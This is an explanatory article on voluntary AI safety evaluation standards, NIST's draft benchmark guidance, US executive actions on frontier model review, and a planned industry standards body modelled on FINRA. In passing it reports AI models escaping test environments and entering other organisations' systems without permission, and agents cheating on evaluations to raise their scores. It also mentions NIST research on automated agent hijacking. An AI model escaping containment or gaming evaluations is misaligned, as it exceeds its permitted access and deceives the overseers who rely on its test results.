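# Voluntary industry standards for AI safety evaluation, and whether they reduce liability and public distrust

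## What is a voluntary standard for AI safety evaluation?

A voluntary standard for AI safety evaluation is a published specification for testing whether an AI model is dangerous. No law requires anyone to follow it. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can prevent it from doing. Evaluators might ask a model several hundred questions about handling viruses, or give it access to a simulated company network and see whether it can break in. The results matter most for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the current limit of capability.

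These companies already test their models, but each does it in its own way and reports what it chooses. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside a model, vary in what they disclose. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, noted that Meta disclosed the training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2. Common standards would make such reports comparable. Supporters in government and industry also hope that standards will make developers behave more safely, lower their exposure to lawsuits and reduce public distrust of AI.

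### How a standard differs from a promise or a law

Standards bodies use the word "standard" more narrowly than people in AI policy, who apply it to almost any document about good conduct. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) reproduce that definition in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. US federal policy adds conditions on the process in OMB (2016), the White House budget office's circular on federal agencies' use of standards. It reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for the work of bodies that are open to interested parties, let no single interest dominate,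 follow documented procedures, hear appeals and seek general agreement. It also excludes "institutional codes of ethics" from the meaning of "standard". ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work, is an AI document that does count as a standard.

A standard in the strict sense sets requirements, while a guideline makes recommendations. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that requirements contain "shall", while guidelines tend to contain "should" or "may" and are not a compliance regime. One AI guideline is the draft that NIST's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), opened for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for technical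 staff who test language models.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something. It is usually less specific than a standard and comes without a test of compliance. For example, at the White House in July 2023, leading AI companies promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, but they did not specify which tests would be sufficient or what results would prevent a release.

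A developer's safety framework, which can be much more detailed, is a document the company publishes on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Even when a framework is careful, the company that wrote it can change it.

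A regulation is legally binding on companies. The best-known AI example is the European Union's AI Act, which uses standards for technical detail. This is one way a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. The US Office of Management and Budget also requires American agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own wherever that is lawful and practical, and agencies can write such a standard into a rule by referring to it. Company practices sometimes become law without going through a standards body. Gupta gives the example of social media platforms, which voluntarily set up complaint procedures for users years before the EU made them compulsory.

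### Methods, thresholds and management systems

Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to illustrate the difference between performance and design standards. A performance standard might set the pressure that the pipe must withstand and describe a test for it, leaving the manufacturer free to choose the material. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter. Federal policy prefers performance standards where they are feasible, because they leave room for better designs.

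The pipe's performance standard combines a test method and a passing threshold, which AI documents tend to separate. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. A method standard would specify how to choose the questions, how many times to run each one, what tools to give the model and how to report the uncertainty in the score. Repetition matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A threshold standard would specify what score is too high for release without stronger safeguards.

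The AI guidelines published so far deal mainly with method. The NIST draft covers choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A July 2026 best-practice document from an international network of government AI testing institutes, NAAIMES (2026), is narrower. It excludes the interpretation of results, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools. Two laboratories that followed it could produce comparable scores but disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

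A standard may omit a threshold for acceptable risk because a number fixed today may be out of date in a year, and because choosing the number is partly a political decision. In comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a standard for auditing bias might have to state how much a system's performance may vary between races or sexes before it counts as biased. Standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions alone. Without a threshold, compliance doesn't show that a system's risk is acceptable, because a developer can measure a danger accurately, find that it is large, and still release the model in full compliance with the standard. For now, the capability thresholds that developers use, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due, come largely from their own safety frameworks.

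Management-system standards cover an organisation's procedures rather than testing its models directly. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, runs and improves its governance of AI, and ISO lists risk assessment, transparency, data protection and security among its components. The standard applies both to frontier developers and to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. A company can meet it by having sound procedures and following them, so compliance does not show how a model would score on a virology test.

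MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 organisations that produces AI benchmarks, describes ISO standards as setting broad objectives and benchmarks as providing numerical measures of them. It is working on ISO's 42119 series for AI testing, and offers its own AILuminate benchmarks as one such measure. The consortium has an obvious interest in this arrangement, but some such division is hard to avoid because ISO standards take roughly three years from proposal to publication, according to NTIA, and a test of a frontier model can become too easy in far less time.

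### Who checks

Conformity assessment means showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. It involves gathering evidence by testing, inspection or audit, deciding whether the evidence is good enough, and issuing a statement that the standard has been met. The value of that statement depends heavily on who does this work. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* distinguishes the supplier (the first party), the buyer or user (the second party) and an independent body with no interest in their dealings (the third party), and gives government a separate role where regulation is involved.

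In self-declaration, the supplier states that its own product conforms. It may run its own tests or pay a laboratory for them, but it signs the statement itself. This is cheap, quick and adequate for many products. Carnahan and Phelps write that purchasers and regulators generally accept it when failure would do little harm, when there are suitable penalties for selling products that do not conform, or when such products can be removed from the market. A frontier model that could help with a biological weapon fits these conditions badly. The harm could be very large, a voluntary standard carries no penalty of its own, and a developer that has let users download a model cannot recall the copies.

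A customer or partner can also do the checking, which is called second-party testing. StandardsPortal, a guide to standards for exporters, places it at the end of design or production, when the buyer wants a factual basis for deciding whether the product complies. For example, a bank might test a model on its own fraud cases before giving it access to accounts. The bank has strong reason to be strict about errors that would cost it money, but much less reason to look for dangers to strangers, such as the model helping someone with a pathogen.

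Independent certification is meant to close that gap. The certifier examines the evidence, issues a certificate and may later check that the product or organisation still conforms. Another body can accredit the certifier by testing its competence and impartiality. Much of this system already exists for ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited certificate in January of that year, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* summarises a later standard for certifiers, with rules on audit time, the choice of audit teams and the withdrawal of certificates. But the certificate covers Anthropic's management system. Nothing comparable exists for a finding that a given model is safe enough, because that would need an agreed threshold. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that without an agreed standard, readers can't tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how much assurance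 the result gives.

### From the 2023 commitments to the plans of 2026

Seven companies were the first to sign the White House commitments of July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, which is why so many frameworks appeared around the Paris summit in February 2025. American policy had changed by then. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's mandatory reporting requirement for powerful models on 20 January 2025, and Vice President Vance used his Paris speech to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as the White House science adviser put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute at NIST became CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), with more emphasis on voluntary standards and work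 with industry. Federal review of models before release returned in June 2026 as a voluntary scheme (PPC Land, 2026). Its terms were not public, and in September a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Trump to release them. The same month The Straits Times (2026) reported, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with the other two companies on such a body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave its planned name and its model, FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates its brokers. People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety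 Group Takes Shape*). On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence that day. They promised outside audits and regular meetings to establish standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so they committed to audits before agreeing on what the auditors should check against.

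### Three claims and their rivals

The first claim is that developers who adopt a standard will run tests they would have skipped, find dangers they would have missed, and delay or restrict models they would have released. This can happen only if the standard requires more than the company was already doing, and if someone notices and cares when the company falls short. Competition makes the second condition hard to meet. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every developer would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the others. A common standard could help by letting companies commit to the same precautions together, but only if they can tell when a rival has stopped complying.

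The rival prediction is empty compliance, in which companies adopt the label, produce the paperwork and carry on as before, or keep the promise only until it becomes expensive. Wildeford cites Google, which pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and formally dropped the pledge in 2025. Researchers could test the two predictions by comparing what developers do before and after adopting a standard, and by comparing adopters with companies that stayed out. The second comparison could mislead, because the most cautious companies may be the first to sign up and would then look safer even if the standard did nothing.

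The second claim, that following a voluntary standard lowers liability, rests on the law of negligence. A person harmed by an AI system may sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. The court must then decide on the standard of care, which is how a reasonable company would have acted in the circumstances. Courts often look at what similar companies do, so a developer that followed a recognised standard can point to it as evidence of reasonable care. A legislature could go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, such as compliance with a named standard.

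The same reasoning can hurt the developer, because once a practice is common in an industry, a plaintiff can cite it against a company that skipped a step or never adopted the standard. Wildeford counts this as an advantage of voluntary commitments, since fear of such suits pushes companies towards safety, but it also raises the legal bar for those companies. Testing also produces records, and a report that a model gave dangerous answers is evidence that the developer knew. Both predictions can be right, since standards may protect companies that comply and expose those that fall short. The average effect on an industry's liability would then depend on how many companies comply. Evidence of the effect would come from court judgments, statutes and the terms that insurers offer.

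The third claim is that standards reduce public distrust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the signing of the accord about the need to build confidence that the technology works as intended. MLCommons argues from crash tests. After the New Car Assessment Program began rating cars for safety, the share of five-star vehicles in one large market rose over several decades from almost nothing to more than 86%. That figure reflects which cars people bought, or which cars manufacturers chose to make, and doesn't measure trust. For a standard to reduce distrust of AI, people would have to hear of it, believe that the testers are competent and independent, and accept that the tests cover what worries them. A good biosecurity score, for example, offers little reassurance to someone who fears losing a job to AI.

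A voluntary standard could also increase public distrust. People may see a standard written by AI companies as the industry assessing itself, and a serious accident involving a certified model could leave them more distrustful than if there had been no certificate. Surveys and experiments can test this by showing people different kinds of assurance and measuring what they believe afterwards. A rise in trust would be welcome only if it were deserved. Open MIC, a non-profit that works with shareholders, warned NTIA that without mandatory standards for audits, companies have an incentive to "social wash" their assessments, giving investors and others an impression of responsibility with no meaningful effort behind it. If that worked, the public would trust models more even though they were no safer than before.

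## How does government help industry write these standards?

In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards. Engineers from rival companies join academics, customers and officials on a standards body's committee, where they debate a text and vote on it. The government takes part, supplies research and often adopts the result. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, signed in 1996, requires federal agencies to prefer such standards to their own. An agency that does otherwise must explain why to the White House budget office. That office's Circular A-119, which defines voluntary consensus standards, encourages agency staff to join the committees as equal members without dominating them.

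NIST coordinates this work across agencies. It belongs to the Commerce Department and has no regulatory power over AI, so it cannot make developers hand over a model, fine them for skipping a test or stop a release. Its guidelines bind a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. Otherwise, developers can ignore guidelines they find useless or too expensive, so NIST depends on their goodwill.

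There is little evidence on how well the arrangement works. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), a paper for NIST, found no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards meet their stated goals of promoting innovation and trust. Most standards bodies do not track the effects of a standard after they finish it.

### What NIST can offer

The simplest way NIST helps is by bringing people together. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announced the resulting report that November, along with plans to update the agency's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. NIST also runs an AI Consortium, which more than 290 organisations had joined through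 a research agreement by March 2026, when NIST (2026) told its outside advisory committee that it planned to redesign the consortium. A later NIST notice describes a consortium with six task groups on different aspects of AI measurement.

NIST also does measurement research, because committees can't standardise a test that nobody knows how to run properly. Its AI testing centre studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations to raise their scores. To measure how much effort a successful attack takes, the centre also built a system that searches for ways to hijack an agent by keeping and varying the attacks that work best. It found that fixed security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduced a report on the statistics of benchmark scores. In July 2026, the agency also launched a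 programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

NIST turns some of this research into draft guidance, which it opens to public comment and revises. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists an early draft on how developers should manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. ANSI, the private institute that coordinates American standards work, describes a newer draft in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own AI tests. Another draft, SP 2400-801, covers how to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than without it.

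Research agreements give the agency access to models and data it could not demand. Under a memorandum of understanding, a developer lets the testing centre use a model before and after release, and the two sides share results in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that government staff can try to break the model's safeguards. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) typically gives the centre access to an outside group's private benchmarks or data. The centre's partners include the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

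The centre's own tests cover general ability, resistance to attack and skills relevant to national security. It chairs a task force on the national security tests, with members from the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. Officials who know classified details about weapons can write questions that a company's staff could not, and can judge whether an answer is really dangerous. The centre also tests Chinese models, which it can do without the developers' cooperation if they publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

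Federal purchasing is the last of these tools and potentially the most forceful. The testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, to support evaluations for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. If the government wrote a voluntary guideline into a contract's terms, any company that wanted the contract would have to follow it.

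### NIST AI 800-2, step by step

The testing centre released NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. The draft draws on the centre's experience of testing frontier models with American companies. Researchers at Princeton University reviewed the draft's three stages practice by practice in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

Under the draft, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software, for example, would first write down what the test should establish. For a high-stakes risk, the test may need to measure the model's best or worst behaviour, since an average can hide a rare dangerous success. The evaluator would then choose a benchmark that fits the objective and consider whether its questions could have been in the model's training data.

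In the second stage, the evaluator chooses the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts at each question and other settings. These choices involve compromises between comparing models fairly, resembling real use, controlling cost and getting the best performance out of the model. The evaluator documents the choices, runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs, such as a faulty answer key that can make a capable model score poorly.

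The third stage covers analysis and reporting. A benchmark score is uncertain because the model may answer the same question differently next time, and because another set of questions might have been harder or easier. With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly *B/n + W/(nk)*. *B* measures how much the model's success rate differs between questions, and *W* measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question.

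Two models might both score 70% on 100 questions, the first by always solving the same 70 and failing the rest, and the second by having a 70% chance on every question. After one attempt at each question, both scores have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, if the questions are a random sample of a larger pool. Five attempts at each question reduce the second model's error to about 2 points but leave the first model's unchanged, because repeating a question whose outcome never varies adds no information. Evaluators would need more questions to reduce the first model's error.

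The draft encourages evaluators to share their settings and to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average. It treats the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Under the draft, evaluators should also qualify their claims, since a high score on software puzzles doesn't establish that a model could break into a defended network.

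NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received by the deadline of 31 March 2026, so the full list of commenters is not public, though some published their own comments. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of a test, while NIST's draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, even though accuracy rose steadily.

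NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups, asked for tests for discrimination in areas such as housing and lending, and for advice on what to do when a test finds that a system is harmful. The alliance had tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race, and concluded that the choice of what to measure carries the highest stakes, because a careful evaluation of the wrong thing would miss the harm. The Box Commons, a small organisation, pointed out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluations, and that many of those readers are not technical.

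The civil rights groups' requests would take the document well beyond measurement technique. Advice on what to do about a harmful system requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which method standards usually leave out. It is unknown how far NIST has accepted these requests, because there is no revised text to compare with the draft. An undated list of the centre's news from late 2026, on a NIST page, shows no final version of AI 800-2.

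The draft has had some influence anyway. In February 2026, the ten-member international network of government testing bodies published a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the consensus reflected much of the centre's work, including AI 800-2. When the network completed its first best-practice document that July, NAAIMES referred readers to AI 800-2 for more detail on testing AI agents. Evaluators in other countries may therefore follow parts of the text before NIST finishes it.

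### From a guideline to a consensus standard

Even if NIST issued a final version of AI 800-2, a standards body would have to take it up before it could become a consensus standard. NIST has been testing a process for bringing texts to these bodies, called "Zero Drafts". The agency asks for suggestions, chooses a topic, publishes an outline for comment, writes a full draft and submits it to a standards body. One of the first two topics is AI testing in general. NIST intends that text to fit with the ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, and asked for comments on its outline by September 2025. As of March 2026, it had not yet published the full draft.

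AI 800-2 is a separate document, but a committee could use it in the same way. Members would first have to turn its recommendations into requirements that an auditor could check. For instance, advice to "consider" reporting results for each question might become a rule that the evaluator shall report them. Companies that had accepted the advice might well resist the rule, since reporting those results could expose embarrassing failures or give away test questions. At ISO, a draft international standard passes only if two-thirds of the participating national members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. NIST can argue for its text in the American delegation but cannot impose it.

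NIST keeps full control of the documents it publishes itself, including its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework. Version 1.0, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It groups the work of handling AI risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Some state laws refer to the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four headings. Version 1.0 is still the latest finished edition.

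A new administration can instruct NIST to rewrite a framework, but it cannot do that to an ISO standard. This is one reason a company might prefer to build its procedures around an ISO standard, even though ISO standards take longer to produce.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and later that year it ran joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. July's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including security research, evaluations of national security risks and work on voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

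Testing therefore survived the change of government, but it now focuses on a narrower set of risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate under its present name. The centre is industry's main contact for testing within the federal government, and it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems, guards against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and works for American "dominance" of international standards. The same organisation tests companies' models, helps them write standards and defends their interests abroad. This may make companies more willing to share their models, but it also gives outsiders a reason to doubt that the centre would publish a damaging result.

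In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Cybersecurity Dive called this a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier security reviews as too burdensome. The White House had begun to reconsider after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. The agreements let officials from several agencies test models, including in classified settings, but it was unclear what standards they would apply. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would need to publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements.

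CAISI is small for its duties. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, whereas the British government had committed £100 million to the task force that became the British equivalent. At the end of 2025, CAISI had offices in San Francisco and Washington and was recruiting engineers, biologists and cyber experts.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, does similar work. It tests models by agreement with the companies and has no power to block a release. Formal British standards come from a separate national standards body, the British Standards Institution. The AI Security Institute contributes to common methods through research and through the international network. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the network's July 2026 meeting.

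### How voluntary is it?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

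The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But it does not set up anything like a consensus standard. The tests are secret, an intelligence agency leads the process, and NIST has only a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to comply with the new process.

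Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model and to Fable, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public altogether until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

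In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. He accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president controls releases without explicit authority from Congress, public rules or a clear way to challenge a decision. He argues that companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat the next request as an order. Some on the right agree, including the Foundation for American Innovation, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

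The administration rejects this description. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents the scheme as a partnership with industry and contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". In July a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. But the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. The order's text supports the official view, since it contains no penalty for staying out. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, takes the same view in its title.

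The White House and its critics disagree mostly because the White House points to the wording of the order, while the critics point to what the government did afterwards. The Anthropic case shows that the government can take a model off the market through export law, whatever the order says. It is weaker evidence of a general licensing system, because Fable was already public, so nobody had refused it permission to launch, and the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court and elsewhere since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that this feud, more than fear of the model, explained the ban.

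OpenAI's case fits the critics' argument better, because it had no such quarrel and still held back a launch when the government asked. The best evidence for the administration would be a developer that declined the review and released a powerful closed model without trouble, but neither case is an example of this.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described some of its terms, citing people familiar with it. The framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American models that anyone can download. Nvidia, which makes downloadable models, can therefore release them without the review that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google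 face. The review is legally voluntary, but it is hard for the companies most affected to refuse. Industry executives said that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has been able to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes keeping those tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers at least know whether the review applies to them.

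## Can the AI companies set and police their own standard?

The federal review of frontier models concentrates on hacking, and the government has kept the review's terms secret. For AI safety more broadly, the Trump administration has relied on the companies to police themselves through the accord that six of them signed in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the six, are also planning their own standards body.

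### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord followed a series of safety failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

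The accord is about a page long and sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino lists. A signatory would monitor a model's abilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. An internal team would check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems found. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls. All of them would report to an independent committee of the board of directors, which would make sure that the company acted on the reports.

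The outside auditor would therefore judge the company's controls, but the accord does not specify how good those controls must be. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. One company could ask its auditor to examine every safeguard on every model, another could ask for only two safeguards on one model, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

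The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might eventually settle what an audit should cover, but they set no deadline. The accord includes no penalty for breaking it and no requirement to publish an auditor's findings, so outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have hired an auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is compatible with both readings, since it mentions that the measures might one day become law but commits nobody to that.

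In early October Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that it has no statutory authority, so it cannot order a signatory to do anything. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that it would put the accord into practice with the six companies. One of its leaders, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may permit the industry to establish a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members.

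### From a supervised body to a private one

The companies at first wanted the government to supervise such a body. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a Lawfare article, traces the idea to Thomas's own April 2026 proposal. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal oversight of AI, and Google's adopted the structure of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

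On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a fuller version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a federally supervised standards body, funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would hand over such a model up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.

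Developers would hand over their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a developer would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to update its tests about every three months and eventually to write its own. Developers would not see those tests in advance, so they could not train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opens with this power.

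A few days later, the press learned that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, describes an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Wall Street firms, which worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, would help the AI companies set the standards. The plan had reached the White House chief of staff but not Trump, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would require.

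Industry leaders were in unusual agreement at this point. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing of models before public release and a body that could limit access to systems it considered too dangerous.

The supervised version then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government. According to Stan, their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Reports of the plan do not describe any enforcement powers or specify whether the Authority would test models itself, as Hassabis had proposed, or only approve the firms that do. In late September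 the name was still tentative, and the working group was considering well-known figures for chief executive.

Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord but are not among the three companies behind the Authority. Microsoft is not among them either, although it founded the Frontier Model Forum with the same three in July 2023 (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*). The Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, lets companies share research and agree on good practice, but it does not license auditors or rule on whether a member has complied. If the Standards Authority works as planned, it will start with fewer companies than the Forum and require more of them.

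### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers, the firms and people who trade securities for customers. Smith (2026), its head of complex investigations, told Congress that its members include most broker-dealers doing business in the country. FINRA counts more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals.

If FINRA's examiners find that a brokerage firm has misled its customers, FINRA can investigate, fine the firm and, in a serious case, expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is severe because federal law makes membership compulsory, so an expelled firm cannot simply carry on outside the organisation.

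The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules and may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. The rules bind members with the force of law. Members fund FINRA, but its board has 12 public governors and only 10 from the industry.

This arrangement developed over decades. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that the government originally left more of the work to the industry's own bodies, including FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Their work turned out to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change their rules, review their disciplinary decisions and enforce the law directly. An AI body without a supervisor would therefore resemble early financial self-regulation more than FINRA.

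### What a voluntary body would lack

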